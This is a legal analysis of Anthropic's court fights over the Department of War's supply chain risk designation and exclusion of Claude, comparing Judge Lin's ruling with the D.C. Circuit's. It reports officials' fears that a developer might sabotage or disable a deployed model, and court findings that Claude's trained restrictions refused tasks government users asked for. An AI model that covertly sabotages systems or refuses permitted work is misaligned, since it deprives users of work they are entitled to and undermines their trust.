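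The test grew out of *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief had put up signs in a town's liquor stores that named a woman and barred anyone from selling her alcohol. The signs disgraced her and took away a right that everyone else in town had. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing before the signs went up.

Lin relied heavily on *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, a decision issued nine days earlier, which Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a panel of the D.C. Circuit. Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances, for driver-assistance systems and autonomous vehicles. In 2024 the Department put Hesai on its public list of "Chinese military companies". Nobody disputed that the label hurt the company's reputation. Other federal laws automatically bar listed companies from certain contracts, grants and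 loans, and that met the "plus" requirement. Losing the right to be considered was enough, so Hesai did not have to name a contract it had lost or wanted.

Garcia held that the Department should have told Hesai what it was planning, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing, before finalizing the decision. The D.C. Circuit had already imposed the same requirements on the State Department when it designates foreign terrorist organizations. National security might justify acting first and explaining later, but only if officials give a "particularized" reason. The Department suggested that companies with advance warning might hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia was unconvinced, partly because Hesai had been on the list once before and knew the Department was interested in it.

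Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a due process claim from the drone maker DJI over the same list, as McNabb (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*. Garcia distinguished the cases in a footnote, explaining that DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its chosen business, whereas Hesai had identified a legal right that it lost. A developer that wants advance notice would therefore do well to point to a formal bar, not just damage to its business.

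The two directives and the designation formally barred Anthropic from working with federal agencies and military contractors, and the designation officially treated it as an adversary. The government argued that Anthropic faced no real stigma because its revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her preliminary injunction had suspended the measures by then. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent if they took full effect.

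Lin then had to decide whether Anthropic should have been allowed to respond before the measures took effect. The government can act first in a real emergency. For example, it can freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts without warning, because a warning would give the group time to move the money. The Department had no comparable reason to hurry. Anthropic could not alter the models already in use, and the Department controlled when it received new ones. Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage.

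Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation on February 24, but he did not tell the company why it might be a security risk. Anthropic learned the factual basis only after it sued. Notice of the reasons could have made a difference, because Michael's main fear came from a misunderstanding of how the technology works. He feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and Lin thought the company could readily have cleared this up. When the government complained that Anthropic should have sent Ramasamy's technical explanation to the Department instead of the court, Lin replied that Anthropic could hardly have rebutted reasons it had not seen.

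The government also argued that Anthropic could act afterward, for example by asking the Department to reconsider or going to court, and that Section 3252 sometimes lets the Department limit what it discloses. Lin held that following a statute does not excuse officials from following the Constitution. Secrecy could not have been the obstacle, since the government had filed the entire administrative record publicly.

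Lin accepted that the Department may often use Section 3252 without warning, either because the threat is urgent or because the target is a foreign actor without due process rights or a hostile party that does little federal business. Anthropic, however, was a domestic company with a lot of federal business. Its due process argument did not succeed in the D.C. Circuit, which found a month later that the separate Section 4713 exclusion did not violate the Constitution.

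### Signs of pretext

Lin also concluded that the Department's security rationale looked like a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a dispute over adding a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court held that agencies must give genuine reasons for important decisions and that courts need not accept contrived ones.

The strongest sign was the order of events. On Friday, February 27, Hegseth publicly directed the Department to designate Anthropic and called the decision final. Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and the designation is dated Tuesday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to start with a preferred result, but that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. The Department had also worked with Anthropic for years without documenting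 any supply chain concerns, and its explanation of the danger kept changing after Anthropic sued.

On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Judges normally review an agency's decision on the agency's own file, which did not include the email. Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith, and added that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. A more innocent explanation for the email is that Michael was mainly worried about the contract terms, which a deal could have fixed. That explanation would not help the government much, because signing a contract would not make a company safe if it was willing to poison military software.

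Lin saw similar contradictions before and after the designation. In February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. In April, the company announced Project Glasswing, which would use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials. Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. The government's submissions did not explain why it would want such help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

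The Mythos talks are weaker evidence than the email. They took place more than a month after the designation and involved other officials, and a government might want a powerful tool badly enough to get it from a company it distrusts. In her First Amendment analysis, Lin used the talks to question the government's security interest, but she did not rely on them when she discussed pretext.

### The boycott and the other agencies

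Even a valid designation would have been much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced, because Section 3252 gives him no power over a military contractor's unrelated work.

At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that the secondary boycott had "no legal effect", according to Law&Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026). When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." The government's remaining defense was that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he had no authority to order it, so there was nothing for a court to review.

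Courts can review an agency's action only once it is final, meaning the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. Lin held that Hegseth's post qualified. As head of the Department, he had told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic "effective immediately". He could enforce the order without any formal penalty by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. The government had never withdrawn the post, and in March it refused to agree to an injunction against the boycott. Lin added that if officials could escape review by showing they lacked authority, courts could never strike down the orders that most clearly exceeded it.

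Anthropic challenged the other agencies under 5 U.S.C. § 558 (Section 558), which forbids agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. The agencies said that choosing among AI models was only "internal IT housekeeping." Lin answered that many of them had expressly cut ties because the president told them to. She then considered whether each agency had made a final decision.

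| Agencies | What Lin found | Who won under Section 558 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments of War, Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy; Federal Housing Finance Agency; General Services Administration; Office of Personnel Management; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | They issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products | Anthropic |
| Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs; Securities and Exchange Commission; NASA | They took steps to comply, but the record did not show a final decision | The government |
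| National Endowment for the Arts; Social Security Administration; Federal Reserve Board; Executive Office of the President | Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence they took part | The government |

The first two groups differ only slightly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told staff that using Claude was "strictly prohibited", while the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance". The distinction made little practical difference to the second group, because Lin held that those agencies had still violated the First and Fifth Amendments.

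Anthropic lost one claim against every defendant, that the president had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order all agencies to stop using its technology. Such claims are modeled on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim because the company had cited four contracting statutes only in passing, and because, under an earlier Supreme Court decision, showing that a president exceeded a statute does not by itself show that he violated the Constitution. Her ruling against the Presidential Directive therefore depends on its retaliatory motive and the lack of notice. A president who had a lawful reason and followed a fair process might still be able to tell every agency to drop a supplier, since she did not rule that out.

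### What Lin ordered

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Department for correction but leave it in force in the meantime, as Garcia had done in *Hesai*. Lin refused because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors in that case, whereas Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The government also could not identify any harm from the five months in which her preliminary injunction had blocked the designation. She vacated the designation, which cancels its legal effect.

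She also held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Canceling the designation would have left the Presidential Directive in place, and agencies could have resumed enforcing it. The president was not a defendant, so the injunction applies to the agencies that would carry out his order.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin declared in a separate order that the government's actions had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. She barred the government from implementing or enforcing the directives. She vacated the designation and returned the matter to the Department. She also vacated the secondary boycott and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out the president's order.

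The government asked for a seven-day delay before the injunction took effect. Lin had granted the same delay in March, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). She refused in August because the government had been complying with the earlier injunction for more than five months and had shown no irreparable harm.

Because Lin returned the matter to the Department, the Department could in principle try to designate Anthropic again. It would need specific grounds for suspecting covert sabotage, which it lacked the first time. It would also have to show Anthropic those grounds before acting, unless it could prove a real emergency.

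The ruling did not require the Department to keep using Claude. MeriTalk reported that Michael had said in June that the Department was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other AI suppliers. After the ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for this, because the Section 4713 exclusion was still in force and Lin had no jurisdiction over it.

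## Why did an appeals court rule the other way in September, and which ruling governs now?

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion on September 25, mainly because that 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252 does, and because two of the three judges disagreed with Lin about the Department's motive. They concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that this did not violate the First Amendment. Both rulings stand because they cover different government actions. The Department and its contractors cannot use Claude on military contracts, but other federal agencies can.

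Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. President Trump appointed both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. Outsiders had filed one brief supporting the government and 15 supporting Anthropic, the latter from groups as different as Catholic theologians and retired military officers.

### The refusal of a stay in April

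The same three judges had earlier denied Anthropic a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion until the court decided the case. The company requested the stay on March 11, two days after filing its petition, and presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Department was still requiring it to supply Claude.

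On April 8 the judges refused. A court considering a stay asks how likely the challenger is to win, and it also weighs the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit's unsigned order turned on the harm. Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", while a stay would have involved judges in how the Department obtained AI during a war. (The United States had gone to war with Iran shortly after the two directives.)

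In their April order, the judges did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. They hinted at the later ruling in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), which described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion. Two weeks earlier, Lin had found that officials were probably punishing the company for its criticism.

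Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument on May 19, Katsas and Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth on this subject. They suggested that the unpredictability of AI models and the Department's loss of trust in the company might together be reason enough to see a risk. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". In the San Francisco case, Lin drew the opposite conclusion from Claude's opacity, because the government had conceded that other companies' models are just as opaque. Henderson told the government's lawyer that the exclusion was "a spectacular overreach", which Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also reported.

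### "Any person" and "manipulate"

Congress passed Section 4713 in December 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a year after the government had ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Congress reused much of the wording of Section 3252 but changed several of the words that mattered most to Lin. It replaced "an adversary" with "any person". In the list of harmful acts, it added extracting data and replaced "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". The section covers the risk that someone will use these acts to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how a product works or how people use it.

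Katsas reasoned that Anthropic is a "person" under this definition, so the Department did not need to show that it was an adversary. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and when Claude refuses a task that a government user needs, Anthropic has denied the government that function. He concluded that this creates the kind of risk Congress described. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

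This argument does not fully apply to the two disputed usage limits, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic also told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in the models it had delivered. Katsas replied that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behavior with each new version it trains, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." He was concerned that Anthropic might train its limits into a later model, where they would take effect automatically.

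Models improve so quickly that a military that declines new versions soon has an outdated system. This is a serious answer to the argument that the Department could decline to install a version it distrusted. In practice, the Department would have to keep trusting Anthropic or find another supplier.

The answer is less persuasive as a reason to single out Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and every customer that wants the latest model depends on the developer's next round of training. On the majority's reading, all of these companies "manipulate" their products. Anthropic differed because it had rejected the "all lawful uses" clause, which the Department could take as a sign that it wanted to keep some control. A company that signed the clause could still train restrictions into its next model, but it would at least have promised not to enforce them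 by contract.

Like Section 3252, Section 4713 allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. For example, the Department might have asked which contractors were using Claude for sensitive work and removed it only there. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had reasonably preferred "a clean break" to the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining every contractor's uses. Under that reasoning, the Department would not have to consider narrower measures in most cases, since examining individual uses nearly always takes longer than banning a product.

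### The refused prompts and the overseas operation

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on past events to show that the risk was more than theoretical. In its introduction, the court stated that Claude's trained restrictions had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. It added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

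In San Francisco, Lin had given little weight to Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial model. Those refusals came from safeguards meant for ordinary customers, so they provide almost no evidence about whether Anthropic would sabotage the military.

The distinction matters less under Section 4713 as Katsas read it. He asked whether Anthropic builds restrictions into its models that can block government work, and its commercial model has such restrictions. Even so, the refusals are weak evidence about the Department's own systems, because they came from a different product with stricter rules. Katsas gave them more weight by treating Claude as a single product that Anthropic habitually restricts.

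Michael wrote in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had also put media reports into the record saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology on January 3, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Palantir is a data analysis company whose military software included Claude.

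Lin had seen no sign of sabotage in the question. The majority focused on how the question affected the Department. A commander who hears that a supplier has doubts about one operation might reasonably worry about relying on that supplier in the next, whatever the supplier intended.

Neither usage limit obviously applies to a raid to capture a foreign leader, which is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor a weapon acting without human control. If Anthropic suggested that its contract might forbid using Claude in the raid, its limits were less clear than the company has maintained, and the Department had a legitimate complaint. If the executive only asked what had happened, Michael's doubts had little basis. Either way, the Department did not act alarmed. It kept using Claude after January 3 and negotiated with Anthropic for another two months.

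### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate", which can simply mean to handle or operate something but often means to control it by deceptive means. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. If a sign bans "knives, guns and other items", the other items are presumably weapons. In Section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts.

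On that reading, Anthropic does not come close to being a supply chain risk, because it told the Department exactly what its limits were. Henderson wrote that Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Lin's reasoning about Section 3252 was very similar, although Henderson was interpreting the broader statute.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not mean to require a bad motive for every item. A person can also "extract data" without malice. And Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" in the newer law, presumably to reach more people.

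But that last change does not settle the argument, because "any person" describes who may pose a risk, while "manipulate" describes what that person might do. Congress may well have wanted to cover an American employee who takes a bribe to plant malicious code, but not a company that openly refuses a contract term. The majority's reading also makes most of the list unnecessary, since anyone who sabotages a product or adds a malicious function to it has manipulated it in the broad sense.

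Kevin Frazier, a writer at Lawfare, sided with Henderson on this point. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), he criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling and argued that the law's legislative history describes different threats from the one the Department saw in Anthropic. He acknowledged that legislative history cannot decide a case by itself, and many judges give it little weight.

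Henderson also worried about the next supplier, which will know that the Department can call it a national security threat if it turns down a demand. The majority could reply that Section 4713 allows much milder measures than Hegseth announced in February. The Department can stop buying a product and keep it out of its contractors' military work, but it cannot order those contractors to cut all ties with the supplier. That limit matters, but the label can still damage a company well beyond the contracts it loses, and the statute's other safeguard, the duty to consider narrower measures, did little to constrain Hegseth.

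### Notice after the exclusion

Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and let it respond before the agency decides. The official in charge may postpone this if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then give notice as soon as practicable. Hegseth claimed urgency, so Anthropic first received notice on March 4, after he had signed the determination. On March 6, the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Anthropic received the supporting materials on March 19 and sent a response. On June 3, Hegseth refused to reconsider.

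Anthropic argued that nothing had been urgent enough to justify skipping the first step. On the statutory claim, the majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since seen the materials and responded to them. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped.

This makes some sense, since by June the Department had Anthropic's explanation of how its technology works and still did not change its mind. But it is harder to persuade an official who has already canceled the contracts and publicly defended the decision than one who has not yet decided. Lin took that view of the Section 3252 designation, and she applied a stricter test of what counts as a harmless error.

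The timing of the refusal to reconsider is also awkward for the government. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that two days after oral argument, the judges asked both sides for more briefs, due June 4. Hegseth issued his refusal one day before that deadline, more than ten weeks after the Department had sent Anthropic its reasons. The court later relied on that refusal to find that the lack of earlier notice had done no harm. Anthropic filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, and the judges combined it with the first. They ordered another round of briefs over Henderson's objection.

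The majority also rejected Anthropic's Fifth Amendment claim. This claim did require the judges to consider urgency, and they held that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward. That is hard to reconcile with the 180-day removal period. The Department might reply that it urgently needed to stop adding Claude to new systems, even if it needed time to remove it from existing ones. Lin had rejected a similar claim of urgency.

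On August 18, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit had ruled against the Department on the same constitutional question in *Hesai*, the case about the Chinese sensor maker. The next day, Anthropic sent the panel hearing its own case a letter attaching a newly issued decision. *Hesai* makes the September ruling harder to explain, because it gave a Chinese company on a military blacklist the right to an advance hearing that the September ruling denied to an American company with a Top Secret clearance. It does not guarantee a win for Anthropic, since the judges in *Hesai* accepted that a real emergency can justify late notice.

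### Two accounts of motive

Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but he found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. In his view, the Department acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

That comparison favors the government. Anthropic had called for AI regulation for years without losing its military work, so its general views probably don't explain what happened in March 2026. Lin had asked specifically about Anthropic's criticism of the Department in the weeks before the punishment.

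The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the whole response, including the boycott, while the D.C. Circuit could review only the Section 4713 exclusion, which looks much more like a customer changing suppliers. Hegseth could in principle have ordered the boycott because he was angry about the publicity and signed the exclusion because he wanted the contract term.

The Section 3252 designation makes that explanation difficult to accept. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 exclusion, over the same dispute, and both courts relied mainly on Michael's account of the reasons. Lin held that the designation was retaliation for speech, while Katsas held that the exclusion was a response to a refusal. It's hard to see how Hegseth could have had such different motives for the two, so at least one of the courts is probably wrong about the facts.

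The burden of proof may explain part of the difference. In San Francisco, it shifted to the government once Lin found that speech was a substantial motive. Katsas found no link between speech and the exclusion, so the government never had to meet that burden.

Neither court held that the First Amendment protects a refusal by itself, and Lin left the question open. The appeals court went further in the government's favor in September by accepting a refusal as a legitimate reason for exclusion. Its ruling means that a developer could lose its military business under Section 4713 even if it had never spoken publicly.

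### The two rulings side by side

| | August ruling (Lin) | September ruling (Katsas and Rao) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Both directives, the Section 3252 designation and other agencies' compliance | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| Definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which means covert hostile acts | "Any person" may manipulate a product; no bad motive needed |
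| Evidence of risk | No specific reason to suspect sabotage | "Ample support" for the Department's conclusion |
| Tasks Claude refused | The CDC was using the commercial model | Trained restrictions can block government work |
| Overseas operation | An executive only asked a question | The dispute left the Department unsure whether Claude would work |
| Narrower measures | The Department showed no sign of having considered any | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
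| Motive | To punish Anthropic's criticism | To respond to a refused contract term |
| Due process | The government had to give notice first | Prompt notice afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation canceled, directives blocked | Exclusion upheld |

Some of these differences come from the statutes. Congress used broader words in Section 4713 and included an exception for urgent cases in the notice requirement. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, but that they did not control a case under the 2018 law. The statutory difference can be overstated, though, since Henderson's dissent read even the broader definition to exclude what Anthropic did.

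The courts disagreed most deeply about how much to trust the Department. Lin found no basis for its fears in the technology or in Anthropic's conduct, but the majority was willing to let the Department avoid a risk that it could not measure. The majority held that Hegseth's job included balancing the risks of a new technology, and that he had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution. Differences between the two statutes cannot explain the disagreement about narrower measures, since both use nearly the same words to require the official to consider them. Nor can they explain the disagreements about motive and due process, because the First and Fifth Amendments apply to both statutes in the same way.

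### What each ruling controls in December 2026

Lin's August judgment binds the agencies that were parties to her case until she, the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court changes it. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling does not cancel it, because the D.C. Circuit, though a higher court, has no authority over a district court in California.

Lin's opinion has much less force in other people's cases. A district court's decision is not binding precedent, even for other judges in the same district, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Another developer could cite her reasoning about retaliation and the term "adversary", and a judge could find it persuasive or ignore it. But a published D.C. Circuit ruling binds later panels of that court and the district court in Washington.

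The appeals court's ruling on Section 4713 effectively applies nationwide, because no other court may review exclusions under that law. A developer in California or Texas that an agency excludes under it will have to bring its case to the same court, which has already decided that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. Courts elsewhere can still follow Lin, however, on the First and Fifth Amendments.

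The August judgment still has practical effect in several places:

- Civilian agencies may not enforce the president's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, so they can buy and use Claude if they wish.
- Military contractors may do business with Anthropic outside their work for the Department, which the Section 4713 exclusion never restricted.
- The Section 3252 designation has no legal effect. This makes little difference to the Department's own use of Claude, because the Section 4713 exclusion covers its information technology more broadly.

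The September ruling changed little within the Department. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed in early September, more than three weeks before the court ruled. That month the Department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data.

It is harder for contractors to tell what counts as using Claude on a military contract. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular project. It said the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, although the government could forbid that in some other way. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by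 the law firm Wiley, lists these statements. They were about a designation that no longer exists, and they do not bind the government when it applies Section 4713.

A cautious contractor might therefore give up Claude even for civilian work, where using it is legal. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider this. If many stop using Claude, Anthropic will lose some of the business that the August ruling was supposed to protect, even if no official orders a boycott. The technology trade association CCIA made a similar complaint about uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

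The September ruling does not itself extend the exclusion to the rest of the government. For a government-wide ban under the 2018 act, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence would each have to issue an exclusion order alongside the secretary of war. An analysis in Lawfare explained that they could do so only after an interagency review, 30 days' notice to Anthropic and a chance for the company to respond. It found no sign that any of this had happened by the time the president posted his order.

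An easier way for a civilian agency to exclude Anthropic would be to use Section 4713 on its own behalf. The agency's head would need to make a written determination and, unless the matter was urgent, notify Anthropic first. Only the D.C. Circuit could review the result. An agency that did this simply to carry out the president's post might violate Lin's injunction, but one with its own written reasons would be less likely to. The most important practical weakness of the August ruling is that it blocks the particular orders Trump and Hegseth gave but leaves the government able to use Section 4713, which has a broader definition that the D.C. Circuit has already accepted.

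### The pending appeals

The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the appeal as No. 26-2011 on April 2, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The Ninth Circuit then paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the preliminary injunction with a permanent one, which usually makes an appeal of the preliminary injunction moot.

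To challenge the August ruling, the government has to appeal the final judgment, normally within 60 days. An appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction, so the government would also need a stay. Lin had already refused to delay her order by even a week. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the September ruling on motive or due process, and it could not review the Section 4713 exclusion. If it agreed with Lin about the Constitution, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about the same dispute, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. Appeals courts cannot disagree with each other about the meaning of "manipulate" in Section 4713, because only one of them hears those cases.

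On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a full-court rehearing, which they seldom do, and usually only when a panel has departed from precedent or the question is exceptionally important. Anthropic argued that both conditions were met. It said that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's decision on the parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished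 for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The conflict with Lin's decision is probably the weakest of these points, since she interpreted a different statute and her rulings do not bind the D.C. Circuit. The due process claim may be more promising because of *Hesai*. Henderson's dissent also offers a reading of the statute that the other judges could adopt instead.

The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they are better evidence that the court is willing to overrule such panels than of how often it does so. If the full court declines, Anthropic will have 90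 days from the date of that refusal to ask the Supreme Court to review the September ruling.

A decision to rehear the case would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment. The Department's exclusion of Claude would still stay in force while the full court reheard the case, unless the judges granted the stay that the panel refused in April.

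## What can the government lawfully do to a developer that refuses a use?

The government can stop buying from a developer that refuses a use, and it can refuse to buy unless the developer removes its usage limits. Neither court doubted this. In March, both sides agreed that the Department could stop using Claude and find another supplier, as Lin noted in the order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Measures beyond the government's own purchases need separate legal authority, which usually requires officials to follow set procedures first.

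### Buying from someone else and ending contracts

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may decide whom to deal with and on what terms. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited that case and described the Department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." Since 1940, Congress has added competition rules, so an agency normally has to let qualified suppliers bid. But the agency decides what it needs, and if it needs a model that it can use for every lawful purpose, a developer that won't offer one doesn't meet the requirement.

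Ending an existing contract is nearly as easy. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for finished work and some of the costs of winding down, but not the profits the contractor expected. Judges seldom question these terminations unless officials acted in bad faith. A termination meant to punish criticism would be unlawful, but Lin wrote that her injunction does not stop agencies from "lawfully terminating" their contracts with Anthropic.

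Termination for default, by contrast, requires a breach and counts against the contractor when it bids for other work. A developer does not breach its existing contract by refusing a new clause. Anthropic's two limits were already in the terms the Department was using, so the company was declining an amendment.

### An "any lawful use" clause in every contract

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 required an "any lawful use" provision, previously a negotiating position, in every contract through which the Department buys AI services. The requirement rests on the freedom to set contract terms that the Supreme Court described in *Perkins* and on the secretary's control over his department.

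Anthropic did not ask Judge Lin to strike down the memorandum, and she did not question it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Department could treat the clause as essential and exclude a company that refused it. A developer that wanted to challenge the rule itself would therefore need a new argument.

A developer could argue that the Department had to seek public comment before adopting a mandatory clause with this much effect on suppliers. A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. § 1707, generally requires agencies to publish a procurement policy for comment if it has a significant effect outside the agency. Winning would probably only delay the clause, because the Department could publish it, take comments and adopt it again.

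A constitutional challenge to an "any lawful use" clause would be harder. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that control what recipients say elsewhere. An "any lawful use" clause covers only the government's use of a product it is buying, so it looks permissible under that distinction. A clause that required a developer to drop the same limits for its private customers, or to stop defending them in public, would be much easier to challenge.

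The General Services Administration (GSA) has considered a similar clause for the civilian government. Under its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers would have had to insert the clause in all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use contractors' AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

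The draft also reached developers that had no contract with the government. Lawyers at Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of its underlying model complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that developer is a set of standard online terms that it cannot negotiate.

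GSA published the draft on March 6, a week after the president's order against Anthropic. On March 19 it extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of its next round of contract updates, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reported. In June it proposed a revised version that scaled back the broad license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several new protections for contractors, including written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government terminates a contract for cause.

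On June 17 the revised clause was still a proposal open for comment. Until GSA adopts a final clause, a civilian agency can accept a developer's usage limits in one contract and reject them in another. The June version suggests that the Department's uniform rule is a policy choice that other parts of the government need not copy.

### Debarment and Section 4713

The government ordinarily keeps a company out of federal contracting by suspending or debarring it. A suspension is temporary and usually lasts while an investigation is under way. A debarment generally lasts up to three years and applies across the executive branch. The usual causes include fraud, bribery and serious failures to perform earlier contracts, though officials can also act on other causes serious enough to cast doubt on whether the company is a responsible contractor. Before debarring a company, an agency must tell it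 the reasons and let it respond. Under the regulations, agencies may use debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

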